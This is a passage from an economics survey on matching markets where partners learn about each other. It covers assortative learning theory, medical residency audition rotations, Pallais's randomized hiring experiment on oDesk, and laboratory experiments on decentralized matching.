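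The model also predicts that young workers earn less than they add to output and older workers earn more, as in the illustration, where newcomers give up pay to work with known partners. Its competitive outcome is efficient because partners can bargain over pay and all information is public. Unequal pairs are therefore part of the best use of the workers, unlike the excessive dating in the marriage market.

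### When only the worker is unknown

Eeckhout and Weng (2021), in *Assortative Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion for a labour market where firms are the clients. Each worker is good or bad, and nobody knows which, but everyone knows whether a firm has high or low productivity. Workers produce output continuously, with noise, and everyone uses it to update their estimate of the worker. Competition sets pay at each moment, and pay cannot depend on what happens later.

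Under strict supermodularity, every equilibrium is assortative. Workers whose estimated chance of being good is above a single cutoff work for highly productive clients, and the rest work for less productive ones. Workers change jobs when new results move that estimate across the cutoff. Neither patience nor slower learning at the more productive clients changes this pattern.

The difference is easier to see if the workers in the two-period illustration are matched with clients instead of with each other. Half the clients are strong and half are weak. A good worker produces 2 with a strong client and 1 with a weak one, while a bad worker produces nothing.

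Placing the known worker with the strong client and the newcomer with the weak one yields 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 in period one. The reverse yields only 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 and has no compensating benefit, because a newcomer's output reveals his type at either client. Even if output revealed type only at strong clients, testing newcomers there would add nothing in period two. Known good workers can already fill all the places at strong clients, and the newcomers at weak clients produce 0.8 on average whether or not anyone knows which of them are good.

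Eeckhout and Weng's theorem covers noisy results and clients that reveal skill at different speeds. To explain why pairing like with like is also efficient, they use the fact that under Bayesian learning, new results may raise or lower the estimate of a worker's skill, but the expected change is always zero. A better client adds more to the output of a worker who is more likely to be good, so giving less promising workers the better clients lowers expected output, however fast those workers learn.

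Learning still affects pay. When output is equally noisy everywhere, it is a better guide to a worker's ability at a highly productive client, because the gap in output between good and bad workers is larger there. Workers just above the cutoff therefore accept a lower wage from such a client than a less productive one would pay them. Like the newcomers in the illustration, they give up wages for information, but this does not change which workers pair with which clients.

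The theories differ in two assumptions about information. Anderson and Smith's workers have to learn about both members of a pair, whereas Eeckhout and Weng's learn only about the worker. A joint result is also hard to interpret when both partners' productivity is uncertain, and a partner with an established reputation makes it easier to tell who was responsible. A client of known productivity may speed up or slow down learning, but the result always clearly reflects on the worker. Eeckhout and Weng identify this as the main difference.

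The models also treat wages differently. In Anderson and Smith's model, pay includes the value of the information that one partner provides to the other. In Eeckhout and Weng's, a client earns the same profit from any worker it might hire and cannot charge separately for future benefits. The difference in wages alone does not explain the contrast, because a planner who could ignore wages in Eeckhout and Weng's model would choose the same long-run assignment as the market.

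Learning about only one side may not guarantee sorting in every version of the model. Anderson and Smith considered a market of workers and firms in which only the workers' quality was uncertain. They found sorting among workers who were almost certainly good or bad, but conjectured that it would fail for those in between. Eeckhout and Weng's theorem rules out this failure under their assumptions, which include continuous learning and competitive wages at each moment. They also show that sorting can fail if workers' skills grow in ways nobody can observe, although growth that everyone can see does not cause this.

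Anderson and Smith's model fits co-authors, bands and other teams whose members share the credit, while Eeckhout and Weng's model is a better fit for an employee whose output can be separated from the firm's. Many jobs have features of both, because an employee of a well-known firm also works with colleagues of uncertain ability. Eeckhout and Weng cite German data, analysed by Jarosch, Rossi-Hansberg and Oberfield, in which workers with better-paid colleagues later had faster wage growth. Good colleagues may teach skills, or their presence may make a worker's existing ability easier to recognise. We cannot tell which from wage growth alone, and only the second involves the kind of learning that undermines sorting in Anderson and Smith's model.

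## Trial periods in medicine, laboratories and online hiring

People usually seek a trial with a partner they already like. If a lasting match follows, the two may have learned that they suit each other, or they may have been likely to match anyway. Records of who stays with whom can't separate learning from this kind of selection. Two cases come closer to separating them: a year in which American medical students lost nearly all their trials, and an experiment that gave jobs to randomly chosen online workers.

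### Audition rotations

Many American medical students spend about a month of their final year working in a hospital department where they hope to train as residents. Students call these stays audition rotations, or away rotations if the department belongs to another school. Doctors there observe the student's work, while the student learns how the department treats its residents. After interviews, students and departments submit rankings of each other to the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which assigns places through deferred acceptance with the students proposing.

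Away rotations resemble the explore-then-commit procedure of Liu and colleagues, except that no platform rotates students through the programs, and students try very few. Hatley, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Changing Signaling Volume Impacts the Importance of Away Rotations*, studied applicants in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery). In the 2024 match, respondents to a national survey had on average applied to 47 programs, attended 12 interviews and done 2.7 away rotations.

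Places for visiting students are scarce too. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) runs a platform for arranging rotations. In 2025–26, students sent 825,812 applications, host institutions made 63,861 offers, and students accepted 44,800, according to AAMC's *The Visiting Student Learning Opportunities (VSLO) Program by the Numbers* (2026). Anesthesiology departments made one offer for about every 31 applications and orthopaedic departments made one for every six, although these counts include applications for alternative dates.

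Students pay for travel and housing themselves. In a 2022–23 survey, also reported by the AAMC, more than half spent $500 to $2,500 on a rotation. In *A Pilot Study of Orthopedic Applicants Regarding Sub-internship Number, Cost, and Preferences*, orthopaedic applicants did 4.2 rotations on average, and over a quarter paid $2,000 to $4,000 for each. At those prices, four rotations would cost $8,000 to $16,000.

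Applicants have some reason to pay for away rotations. The same study cites a survey in which 86 per cent of program directors said that an away rotation makes an applicant more competitive at that program. Directors also value qualities that are easier to judge over a month than in a day of interviews. In NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2026), 89 per cent of responding directors said they had used interpersonal skills to rank applicants, and 74 per cent had used feedback from current residents. Directors who used these factors rated both as very important, but only 12.7 per cent of directors responded.

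### Who stays where they rotated

The share of residents who end up where they rotated varies by specialty. *COVID-19 Implications on Clinical Clerkships and the Residency Application Process* cites pre-pandemic figures of 57 per cent for orthopaedic surgery and 44 per cent for plastic surgery, which include students who stayed at their own school. *Recent Trends in the Effect of Race and Gender* cites a figure of 36 per cent for orthopaedic applicants who matched where they had auditioned. The share is much lower in emergency medicine. Kaminsky, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Away Rotations on Emergency Medicine Match Rates*, collected records from 11 academic programs. Among 384 residents who matched after the pandemic year, 22 per cent had rotated at their program, and 12 per cent had done so as visitors from another school.

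Other studies compare the programs where a student rotated with the other programs the student applied to. They report odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of matching at a program divided by the chance of not matching there. Hatley and colleagues estimate that a rotation multiplies the odds by 12 in otolaryngology. *Matching into competitive surgical residencies* reports an odds ratio of 3.2 for a group of surgical specialties. If a student would otherwise have a 1 per cent chance at a program, the first estimate implies a chance of about 11 per cent after a rotation, and the second about 3 per cent.

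Both estimates adjust for grades, test scores and geographic ties, but neither can fully adjust for how much the two sides already wanted each other. A student who hopes to live in Boston will probably rotate there and rank Boston programs highly. Departments also choose their visitors, and they may pick students they would have ranked highly anyway.

The odds ratio can also understate learning. A student who discovers a bad fit during a rotation has learned something important, but the rotation counts as a failure to match. Students can match at only one program, so one who does three rotations will fail to match at two or more of them, however much she learned.

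The reasons students give are better evidence of learning. In *A Pilot Study of Orthopedic Applicants*, location most influenced where applicants chose to rotate, but contact with residents most influenced how they finally ranked programs. Something they saw during the application season seems to have changed their minds, or at least given them new reasons for their choice.

A rotation can also help by showing a program that the student is serious about it. In 2021, otolaryngology introduced "preference signals", which let each student declare special interest in a limited number of programs, five in the first year and 25 by 2024. If rotations had helped mainly by showing interest, this easier way of showing it should have made them less important. Hatley and colleagues found that the odds ratio for rotations was 44 per cent lower in 2024 than before signals existed.

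I would not put much weight on that decline.

It is not statistically clear without adjusting for signals and applicants' characteristics. By 2024 advisers were telling students to signal the programs where they had rotated, so the effects of signals and rotations are hard to separate. Even in 2024, a rotation multiplied the odds by about ten.

### The year without away rotations

In 2020, the pandemic led medical organisations to stop or sharply restrict away rotations for students in the 2021 match. Otolaryngology applicants' average number of away rotations fell from 2.2 in the 2020 match to 0.29 in the 2021 match. *Evaluating the Integrated Plastic Surgery Residency Match During the Novel Coronavirus Pandemic* describes an exception in plastic surgery for some students whose own school had no program. Because nearly all other students lost the option, a comparison between years does not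 depend on which students chose to rotate.

If rotations help students and programs discover each other, their loss should favor the programs that students already know. Two studies traced where new residents had gone to medical school, using programs' websites and social media. Whisonant, Shahriari and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of COVID-19 on the Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Match*, covered one specialty, and Whisonant, Shahriari and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and the Otolaryngology Match*, covered the other. Their counts give the following shares, rounded to whole numbers:

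| Where residents matched | Orthopaedics, 2017–20 | Orthopaedics, 2021 | Otolaryngology, 2017–20 | Otolaryngology, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own school's program | 21% | 27% | 19% | 29% |
| Elsewhere in the same state | 12% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Elsewhere in the same region | 28% | 22% | 27% | 19% |
| Another region | 39% | 40% | 46% | 44% |

Home programs gained mostly at the expense of other programs in the same region, whose share fell in both specialties. If students had mainly wanted to stay near family and friends during the pandemic, those nearby programs should have gained too. Students' familiarity with their home program fits the pattern better, although some may have wanted to avoid moving house.

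Results varied across other specialties. Whisonant and colleagues cite a rise of 8.4 percentage points in home matches for plastic surgery and, in their otolaryngology study, a rise of about 9 points for dermatology. In neurology, *No Geographic Distribution Change Among Residency Applicants in the Neurology Match* found no shift in where applicants matched.

Interviews also moved online that year, so students saw fewer programs in person and programs met fewer students. Dermatology data help separate the effects of the two changes. *Changing Perceptions About the Dermatology Residency Application Process* reports that home matches were more common in the 2020–21 cycle than in earlier years or in 2021–22, when students could again do one or two away rotations. National guidance still recommended virtual interviews in 2021–22, so the return of rotations explains the fall in home matches better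 than the interview format does, though students may also have been less anxious about moving by then.

The emergency medicine programs that Kaminsky and colleagues studied kept their interviews online after the pandemic. If online interviews had made programs and students rely more on rotations, the share of residents who had been visiting students should have risen. It was 12.5 per cent before the pandemic and 12.2 per cent afterwards. With only 11 programs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points in either direction.

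Some students in the 2021 match did rotations by video instead. *Association of Virtual Away Rotations With Residency Applicant Outcomes in Otolaryngology* covers 115 applicants, 35 of whom did at least one virtual rotation. Four of the 35 matched at a program where they had done one. Applicants who did virtual rotations received more interview offers than the others, but they also tended to apply to more programs, and the share of their applications that led to an interview was not significantly different.

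The suspension moved roughly one otolaryngology resident in ten, and one orthopaedic resident in sixteen, to a home program. This is good evidence that away rotations affect who matches with whom, but it does not measure the full effect, because some students may have switched from one outside program to another. Others may have matched at the program where they would have rotated, and we would need to know how many did to tell how much of the usual pattern is selection. Whisonant and colleagues also did not track whether more residents regretted their match or left.

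### Laboratory rotations

Doctoral students in many American biomedical programs try out supervisors in a similar way. They typically spend part of their first year in two to four laboratories, for several weeks each, and then ask one supervisor to take them on. The supervisor, who has seen them work, can refuse. Usually no clearing house collects rankings, so a student who likes the first laboratory must weigh the value of trying another against the risk that someone else takes the place there.

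A student's choice of supervisor shapes several years of work, yet *Choosing to succeed?* says that little research exists on how students choose. It cites evidence that a poor fit leaves student and supervisor with conflicting expectations and harms the student's later experience.

Programs that combine a medical degree with a doctorate provide evidence on what can be learned about students before they arrive. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* found that applicants' records could not predict who would later leave, even when combined with the admissions committees' scores, which took interviews into account. The study puts average attrition at 10 to 15 per cent. *Exploring Reasons That U.S. MD-PhD Students Enter and Leave Their Dual-Degree Programs* cites rates from 3 to 34 per cent across 24 programs, and 27 per cent in a national cohort.

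Rotations may be useful, because the causes of later exits seem hard to see at admission, but these findings do not show that rotations reveal those causes. Students leave for many reasons unrelated to a supervisor. The committees had also already rejected the applicants they thought least suitable, and prediction is harder among the similar students who remain.

Comparing students who did more rotations with those who did fewer would not show whether extra rotations help. Students often add a rotation because earlier ones went badly, so extra rotations could be associated with more exits even if each one helped. A fairer test would use a change unrelated to the students, such as a program raising its required number of rotations from two to three.

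### A first job at random

Selection is easiest to rule out when a researcher chooses at random who gets a trial. Pallais (2013) did this on oDesk, an online marketplace for hiring remote workers, in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2014. She advertised data-entry jobs and received applications from 3,767 workers who asked for no more than $3 an hour. She hired 952 of them at random, each for up to ten hours of copying census records into a spreadsheet.

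Workers who did the job received a public rating from one to five, based on their speed, accuracy, punctuality and attention to instructions. Pallais also varied the public comments. Half of the hired workers were eligible only for a "coarse" comment, a single sentence saying they were a pleasure to work with. In the other half, those with a rating of at least four received a "detailed" comment, which added whether they had met the deadline and followed the instructions, and how they ranked in speed and accuracy. Her university's ethics committee did not allow detailed comments for workers with lower ratings.

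About 18 per cent of the hired workers never did the job. Pallais kept them in their groups because dropping them would have reintroduced selection bias. The table shows the workers' outcomes on oDesk over the next two months, not counting the experimental job.

| | Not hired | Hired, coarse comment | Hired, detailed comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers who found work | 12% | 30% | Similar to coarse |
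| Newcomers' average earnings | $10 | $27 | Similar to coarse |
| Experienced workers who found work | 55% | 53% | 69% |
| Experienced workers' average earnings | $121 | $101 | $187 |

One short job almost tripled both newcomers' chance of finding work and their average earnings. Experienced workers did not clearly benefit from another job with a coarse comment, and the drop in their earnings from $121 to $101 is not statistically significant. Clients already had ratings for these workers, and another rating added little information because 64 per cent of low-wage data-entry workers on oDesk received a perfect five. Detailed comments did give clients new information about experienced workers.

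The reason the details did not help newcomers is less obvious. Pallais suggests that clients were closer to hiring experienced workers, so more information was more likely to change the decision. Experienced workers were also somewhat more likely to earn a rating high enough for a detailed comment.

More information helped some workers and hurt others. Among workers with ratings of four or five, those with coarse comments earned $54 on average. Revealing that a worker had met the deadline raised earnings by $24 on average over two months, while revealing a missed deadline lowered them by $35.

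### Why the first job helped

Because hiring was random, better workers were not more likely to get the jobs. The jobs could still have helped workers in ways other than revealing their ability, such as by building their skills. But workers spent only 7.6 hours on the task on average, and those with detailed comments had done the same task as those with coarse ones.

Clients might also have been impressed that somebody had hired the worker at all. They could see this as soon as the job began, but the ratings appeared only nine to eleven days later. During the job, the workers were no more likely than the others to find work with another client, but their prospects improved in the first week after the ratings appeared.

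Hired workers applied for more jobs afterwards, which explains part of their gain, but each application was also more likely to succeed. The average gain in total earnings from being hired grew from about $20 after two months to $66 after six. If the ratings had been too generous, the benefit should have faded as clients discovered the workers' true ability.

A hospital that hosts a student on an audition rotation can use what it learns to fill its own places. On oDesk, the client that tries a newcomer spends its own time on the trial, and its public rating helps every other client. A newcomer would be willing to pay for the chance, but wages on oDesk could not fall below zero. More than half of the clients offered only one job, so they had little to gain from discovering a good worker. Pallais concludes that clients hire too few newcomers, as theories of scarce trial jobs predict.

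### What happened to other workers

If the hired workers had just taken jobs from others, the market would have gained much less. The experiment did not randomize at the market level, so Pallais compared oDesk's 74 job categories, some of which received many of the newly rated workers and some hardly any. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because it assumes that the categories would otherwise have followed their earlier trends.

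Employment rose more in the affected categories than in others. Pallais estimates that the workers she had hired gained about 1,010 hours of work a week, while the whole market gained about 950. By this estimate, only about 6 per cent of the hired workers' extra hours would otherwise have gone to other workers.

Other workers earned lower wages because clients had more workers of proven ability to choose from. Hourly pay across the market fell by about 22 cents, with most of the drop coming from data entry jobs. This transfers money from workers to clients, so it does not reduce the total gain, but it is a loss to workers who already had good ratings.

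Over six months, the additional work raised workers' earnings by about $52,000 and clients' profits by about $2,800. From these gains, Pallais subtracted the value of everyone's time, including the hours spent on the original data entry, which produced nothing useful. Even under her most cautious assumptions, the market had a net gain of more than $2,700.

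## Laboratory markets in which people do not know each other's values

Pallais could see whom oDesk's clients hired, but not whether a worker and a client would both have preferred each other to the partners they had. Laboratory experimenters can check this because they pay participants according to their final partner, and so know everyone's preferences. They also decide how much of those preferences each participant can see, and record every offer.

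### The baseline, with all payoffs public

Echenique, Robinson-Cortés and Yariv (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Matching*, placed eight participants on each side of a market and showed everyone the full table of payoffs. Anyone could make an offer at any time, and accepting a new partner ended an existing match. The market closed after 30 seconds without an offer. Participants earned money only from their final matches, and partners could not pay each other.

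| Market | Stable results |
|---|---|
| One stable matching | 27 of 30 |
| Two separate groups of four a side, with two stable matchings in each | 33 of 35 |
| Three possible stable partners for everyone | 15 of 20 |
| Eight a side, but only one side makes offers | 26 of 43 |
| Fifteen a side | 8 of 12 |

The main experiment, shown in the first three rows, had a success rate of 88 per cent. On average, these markets reached their final matching in less than two minutes.

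When everyone had three possible stable partners, deferred acceptance would have given one side its best stable matching. None of the 15 markets that ended in a stable matching reached that outcome. Twelve reached the median stable matching, in which everyone gets the middle one of their three stable partners. Participants most often made offers to their best stable partner, for whom they were the worst stable partner. Those offers succeeded 27 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for offers to the middle partner.

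When only one side could make offers, four of the five stable results were still the median stable matching. Groups with two stable matchings have no median, and in those groups the proposers got their best stable matching in 12 of 14 stable results.

### Knowing only one's own payoffs

In *Equilibrium Selection and the Role of Information in Repeated Matching Markets* (2007), Haruvy and Ünver tested whether deferred acceptance predicts what happens when the same people match repeatedly. Four clients faced four workers. In each period, every client made one offer and every worker could accept one. A match paid each partner between 1 and 4 tokens, and anyone left unmatched lost 1 token. Each group played three markets, lasting 30, 60 and 60 periods, and every period counted towards participants' earnings. Each market had two stable matchings, one best for the clients and the other best for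 the workers.

Participants in half the groups saw everyone's payoffs and all past offers, while those in the other half saw only their own payoffs and the offers they made or received. In some groups, Haruvy and Ünver also replaced the workers with a computer that always accepted the best offer. They counted an outcome as reached if it occurred in at least six of a market's last ten periods, or came close to that standard.

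| | Clients' best stable matching | Workers' best stable matching | Other matching | Nothing settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs only, human workers | 22 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Own payoffs only, computerised workers | 19 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| All payoffs public, human workers | 15 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| All payoffs public, computerised workers | 20 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

With human workers, 26 of 27 markets were stable when payoffs were hidden, compared with 19 of 24 when they were public. These 51 results came from only 17 groups, so they are weak evidence that hiding payoffs helps, but nothing in them suggests that it hurts. The clients' best stable matching was by far the most common result in every condition. Haruvy and Ünver write in their introduction that clients facing computerised workers with hidden payoffs "almost always" reached it, but the count is 19 of 30.

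Public payoffs should have helped the workers, who could use them to work out which offers to refuse. In the first market, the matching that is best for clients pairs client 1 with a worker here called Finn and client 4 with one called Vera. Both workers earn 3 tokens a period, and both would earn 4 if they swapped clients. Suppose Vera refuses client 4, and clients go down their lists when they are refused. Client 4 asks a third worker, who refuses, and then Finn, who accepts and leaves client 1. Client 1 then asks Vera. By then she has lost 1 token a period for three periods instead of earning 3 a period, so she has given up 12 tokens to gain 1 more per period. The refusal raises her total earnings only if more than 12 periods are left, and this market lasts 30.

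Few workers seem to have tried this. With human workers, the matching that was best for workers was about as common when payoffs were hidden as when they were public. It also occurred five times with computerised workers. Those workers never refuse their best offer, so the clients must have caused those five results.

Public payoffs did change which worker clients started with. With human workers and hidden payoffs, the share of clients that began with their favorite rose from 64 per cent in the first market to 97 per cent in the third. With public payoffs it fell from 72 to 38 per cent, as clients learned to skip workers who were likely to refuse them. This saved time and raised payoffs early on, but with human workers most of the gain had disappeared by the last ten periods.

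Later experiments also show that people can reach stable matchings without seeing others' payoffs. Pais, Pintér and Veszteg (2017), in *Decentralized Matching Markets With(out) Frictions*, found that hiding payoffs led to more offers but did not affect stability or efficiency unless searching was costly. Comola and Fafchamps (2017), in *An Experimental Study on Decentralized Networked Markets*, let participants have several partners and likewise found that more information mainly sped up the process.

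### Finding out what a partner is worth

In all these markets, participants knew what they would earn with each partner and could learn only about other people's preferences from offers and refusals. In *Paying to Match*, Agranov, Dianat and colleagues (2025) hid the value of the match itself. Their markets had a low, a medium and a high type on each side, and partners could divide their joint output as they liked.

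| Pair | Supermodular output | Submodular output |
|---|---|---|
| Low and low | 8 | 8 |
| Low and medium | 16 | 32 |
| Low and high | 24 | 56 |
| Medium and medium | 32 | 48 |
| Medium and high | 48 | 64 |
| High and high | 72 | 72 |

With supermodular output, pairing like with like gives the largest total, 112. With submodular output, the best arrangement pairs each high type with a low type and the two medium types with each other, for a total of 160.

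In half the sessions, everyone saw the whole table of values. In the others, a high type in the supermodular market, for example, knew that the three possible partners were worth 24, 48 and 72, but not which was which. Proposers specified only what the other person would receive. If that person accepted, both learned their joint output, and the proposer kept the remainder or, if it was negative, cancelled the match. Someone who matched with two different partners could therefore work out the value of all three. As in the baseline experiment, matches were temporary until activity stopped, and participants were paid only for their last match.

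Each row below covers 80 markets. The last column also counts efficient outcomes in which no pair could gain more than 5 tokens, or 50 cents, by leaving their partners.

| | Efficient pairs | Stable | Stable to within 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermodular, values public | 94% | 78% | 93% |
| Supermodular, values hidden | 84% | 54% | 78% |
| Submodular, values public | 73% | 14% | 58% |
| Submodular, values hidden | 39% | 3% | 19% |

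### Why the payments were harder than the pairs

In a stable outcome, pairs are efficient and payments are set so that no two people could both earn more by leaving their partners for each other. Equal shares meet this payment condition in the supermodular market, where high types get 36 each, medium types 16 and low types 4. For example, a high and a medium type from different couples earn 52 in total but could produce only 48 together.

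In the submodular market, equal shares would give each high type 28. The two high types would have 56 between them but could produce 72 together, so they would leave their partners. The medium types mean that the high types need even more than 72. Each high type and the medium type on the other side must have at least 64 between them, or 128 for all four. The two medium types have only 48 to share, so the high types need at least 80, an average of 40 each.

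High types earned just below this figure on average, with 38.9 when values were public and 36.3 when they were hidden. These averages include markets with the wrong pairs, but they suggest that payments to high types were too low. The submodular market has a larger set of stable payments than the supermodular one. It is difficult because the obvious division is outside that set, so participants have to find a better one through competing offers.

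A habit of sharing equally cannot be the whole explanation. If everyone had insisted on equal shares, people in the submodular markets would have matched with others of their own type. That happened in only 1 per cent of these markets when values were public and 8 per cent when they were hidden. Some markets did stall because the two high types, who produce more together than any other pair, matched early and stayed together.

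Participants also lost less than the low rates of stability suggest. Even with submodular output and hidden values, they earned an average of 150.5 of the possible 160 tokens, or 94 per cent. A measure such as subset instability, which shows how much a group could gain by leaving, would distinguish these near misses from serious failures.

### Informed participants who stayed put

By the end of the hidden-value markets, an average of 5.4 of the six participants in supermodular markets and 5.7 in submodular markets had matched with enough partners to know how much they valued each possible partner. Everyone on at least one side had learned this in 88 per cent of supermodular markets and 95 per cent of submodular markets.

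Agranov and colleagues use a lenient definition of stability for markets with hidden values, under which a pair blocks a matching only if one of its members has learned enough from past matches to know that the move would be profitable. When everyone on one side is informed, every possible pair includes someone who knows its value, so the lenient definition gives the same result as the ordinary one. Of the submodular markets, 3 per cent were fully stable and 5 per cent had neither side fully informed, so at most 8 per cent can have been stable even under the lenient definition.

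Agranov and colleagues consider several reasons why informed people did not pursue available gains. Forgetting explains only part of it, since even if everyone had forgotten their first three matches, one side would still have known enough in about 70 per cent of markets. Extreme pessimism about what other partners would demand could account for much of the pattern. So could a habit of making no more offers after reaching a satisfactory payoff. Participants made few offers when they were earning a lot, but they were seldom in that position, which weakens this evidence for the habit.

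### Which convergence results this supports

When people know their own preferences and cannot pay each other, the experiments support the conclusion of Roth and Vande Vate's theorem that a market without a clearing house can find a stable matching, but not the random process behind it. In the baseline markets, where each participant had three stable partners, simulated random blocking took an average of 682 offers to reach stability, while participants made 59. Across the main experiment, participants turned down 37 per cent of the offers that were better than their current match, which seems to have kept them out of the cycles the simulations got stuck in.

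Time limits and market size affect stability even when payoffs are public. *Experiments on Matching Markets* (Hakimov and Kübler, 2019) describes an experiment by Pais and colleagues with public payoffs, free offers and a four-minute limit. In that experiment, 69 per cent of markets with five people on each side were stable, but only 28 per cent of those with ten were.

The results of Agranov and colleagues are harder to reconcile with models in which people learn by matching. Chen and Hu proved that blocking and updating eventually lead to stability, but their process continues as long as any pair can block. Participants in the experiment stopped while such pairs remained, often with the information they needed. The trial-and-error rules of Shah and colleagues also assume that people who are content still experiment occasionally. The experiment casts doubt on these assumptions about behaviour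 but does not contradict the theorems.

None of these experiments directly tested the inference that client 4 used to work out Kim's type from the fact that nobody else had moved. *Learning in matching markets with incomplete information* (Gui, He and Hu, 2025) is a registered plan for such a test. Two workers know which of three payoff tables applies, but two clients do not. In some markets a client has to learn from a worker's proposal, in others from a match between the other two participants, and in others from the absence of such a match. The planned end date was August 2026, and the registration gives no results.

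These experiments also don't test the guarantees for repeated noisy trials. In Agranov and colleagues' markets, one match revealed a pair's exact output and temporary matches paid nothing, so participants never gave up a period's earnings to try a new partner. Haruvy and Ünver paid participants for every period, but those participants already knew each partner's value.

### A trial followed by a binding match

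There also seems to be no experiment in which people learn each other's types in a separate trial period and then enter a match they cannot leave. Some designs make matches binding without a trial. Hakimov and Kübler describe a version of Pais and colleagues' experiment in which a couple left the market as soon as one accepted the other's offer. Markets settled faster but were less often stable. In *Costly information acquisition in centralized matching markets* (Hakimov, Kübler and Pan, 2023), students could learn about universities at a cost before the match, but there was no trial in which both sides learned.

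The closest design, from *Institutions and Contract Enforcement* (Falk, Huffman and Macleod, 2008), studies effort. In its 18-period labour market, a client could freely drop a worker after the first hire. If the client rehired the worker in the next period, only the worker could end the relationship, and the client could not cut the wage. Workers tried especially hard during this probation and much less hard once the client was committed. When clients could dismiss workers at any time, the pattern was the reverse.

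This is the moral hazard that Holmstrom studied, in a market with a trial period followed by a commitment. But effort cost every worker the same, so clients had no differences in skill to discover. If workers had differed in skill, a client would have had to judge how much of a worker's good performance during probation came from ability and how much from effort that would stop once the client committed. Falk and colleagues also did not examine whether the resulting pairs were stable.
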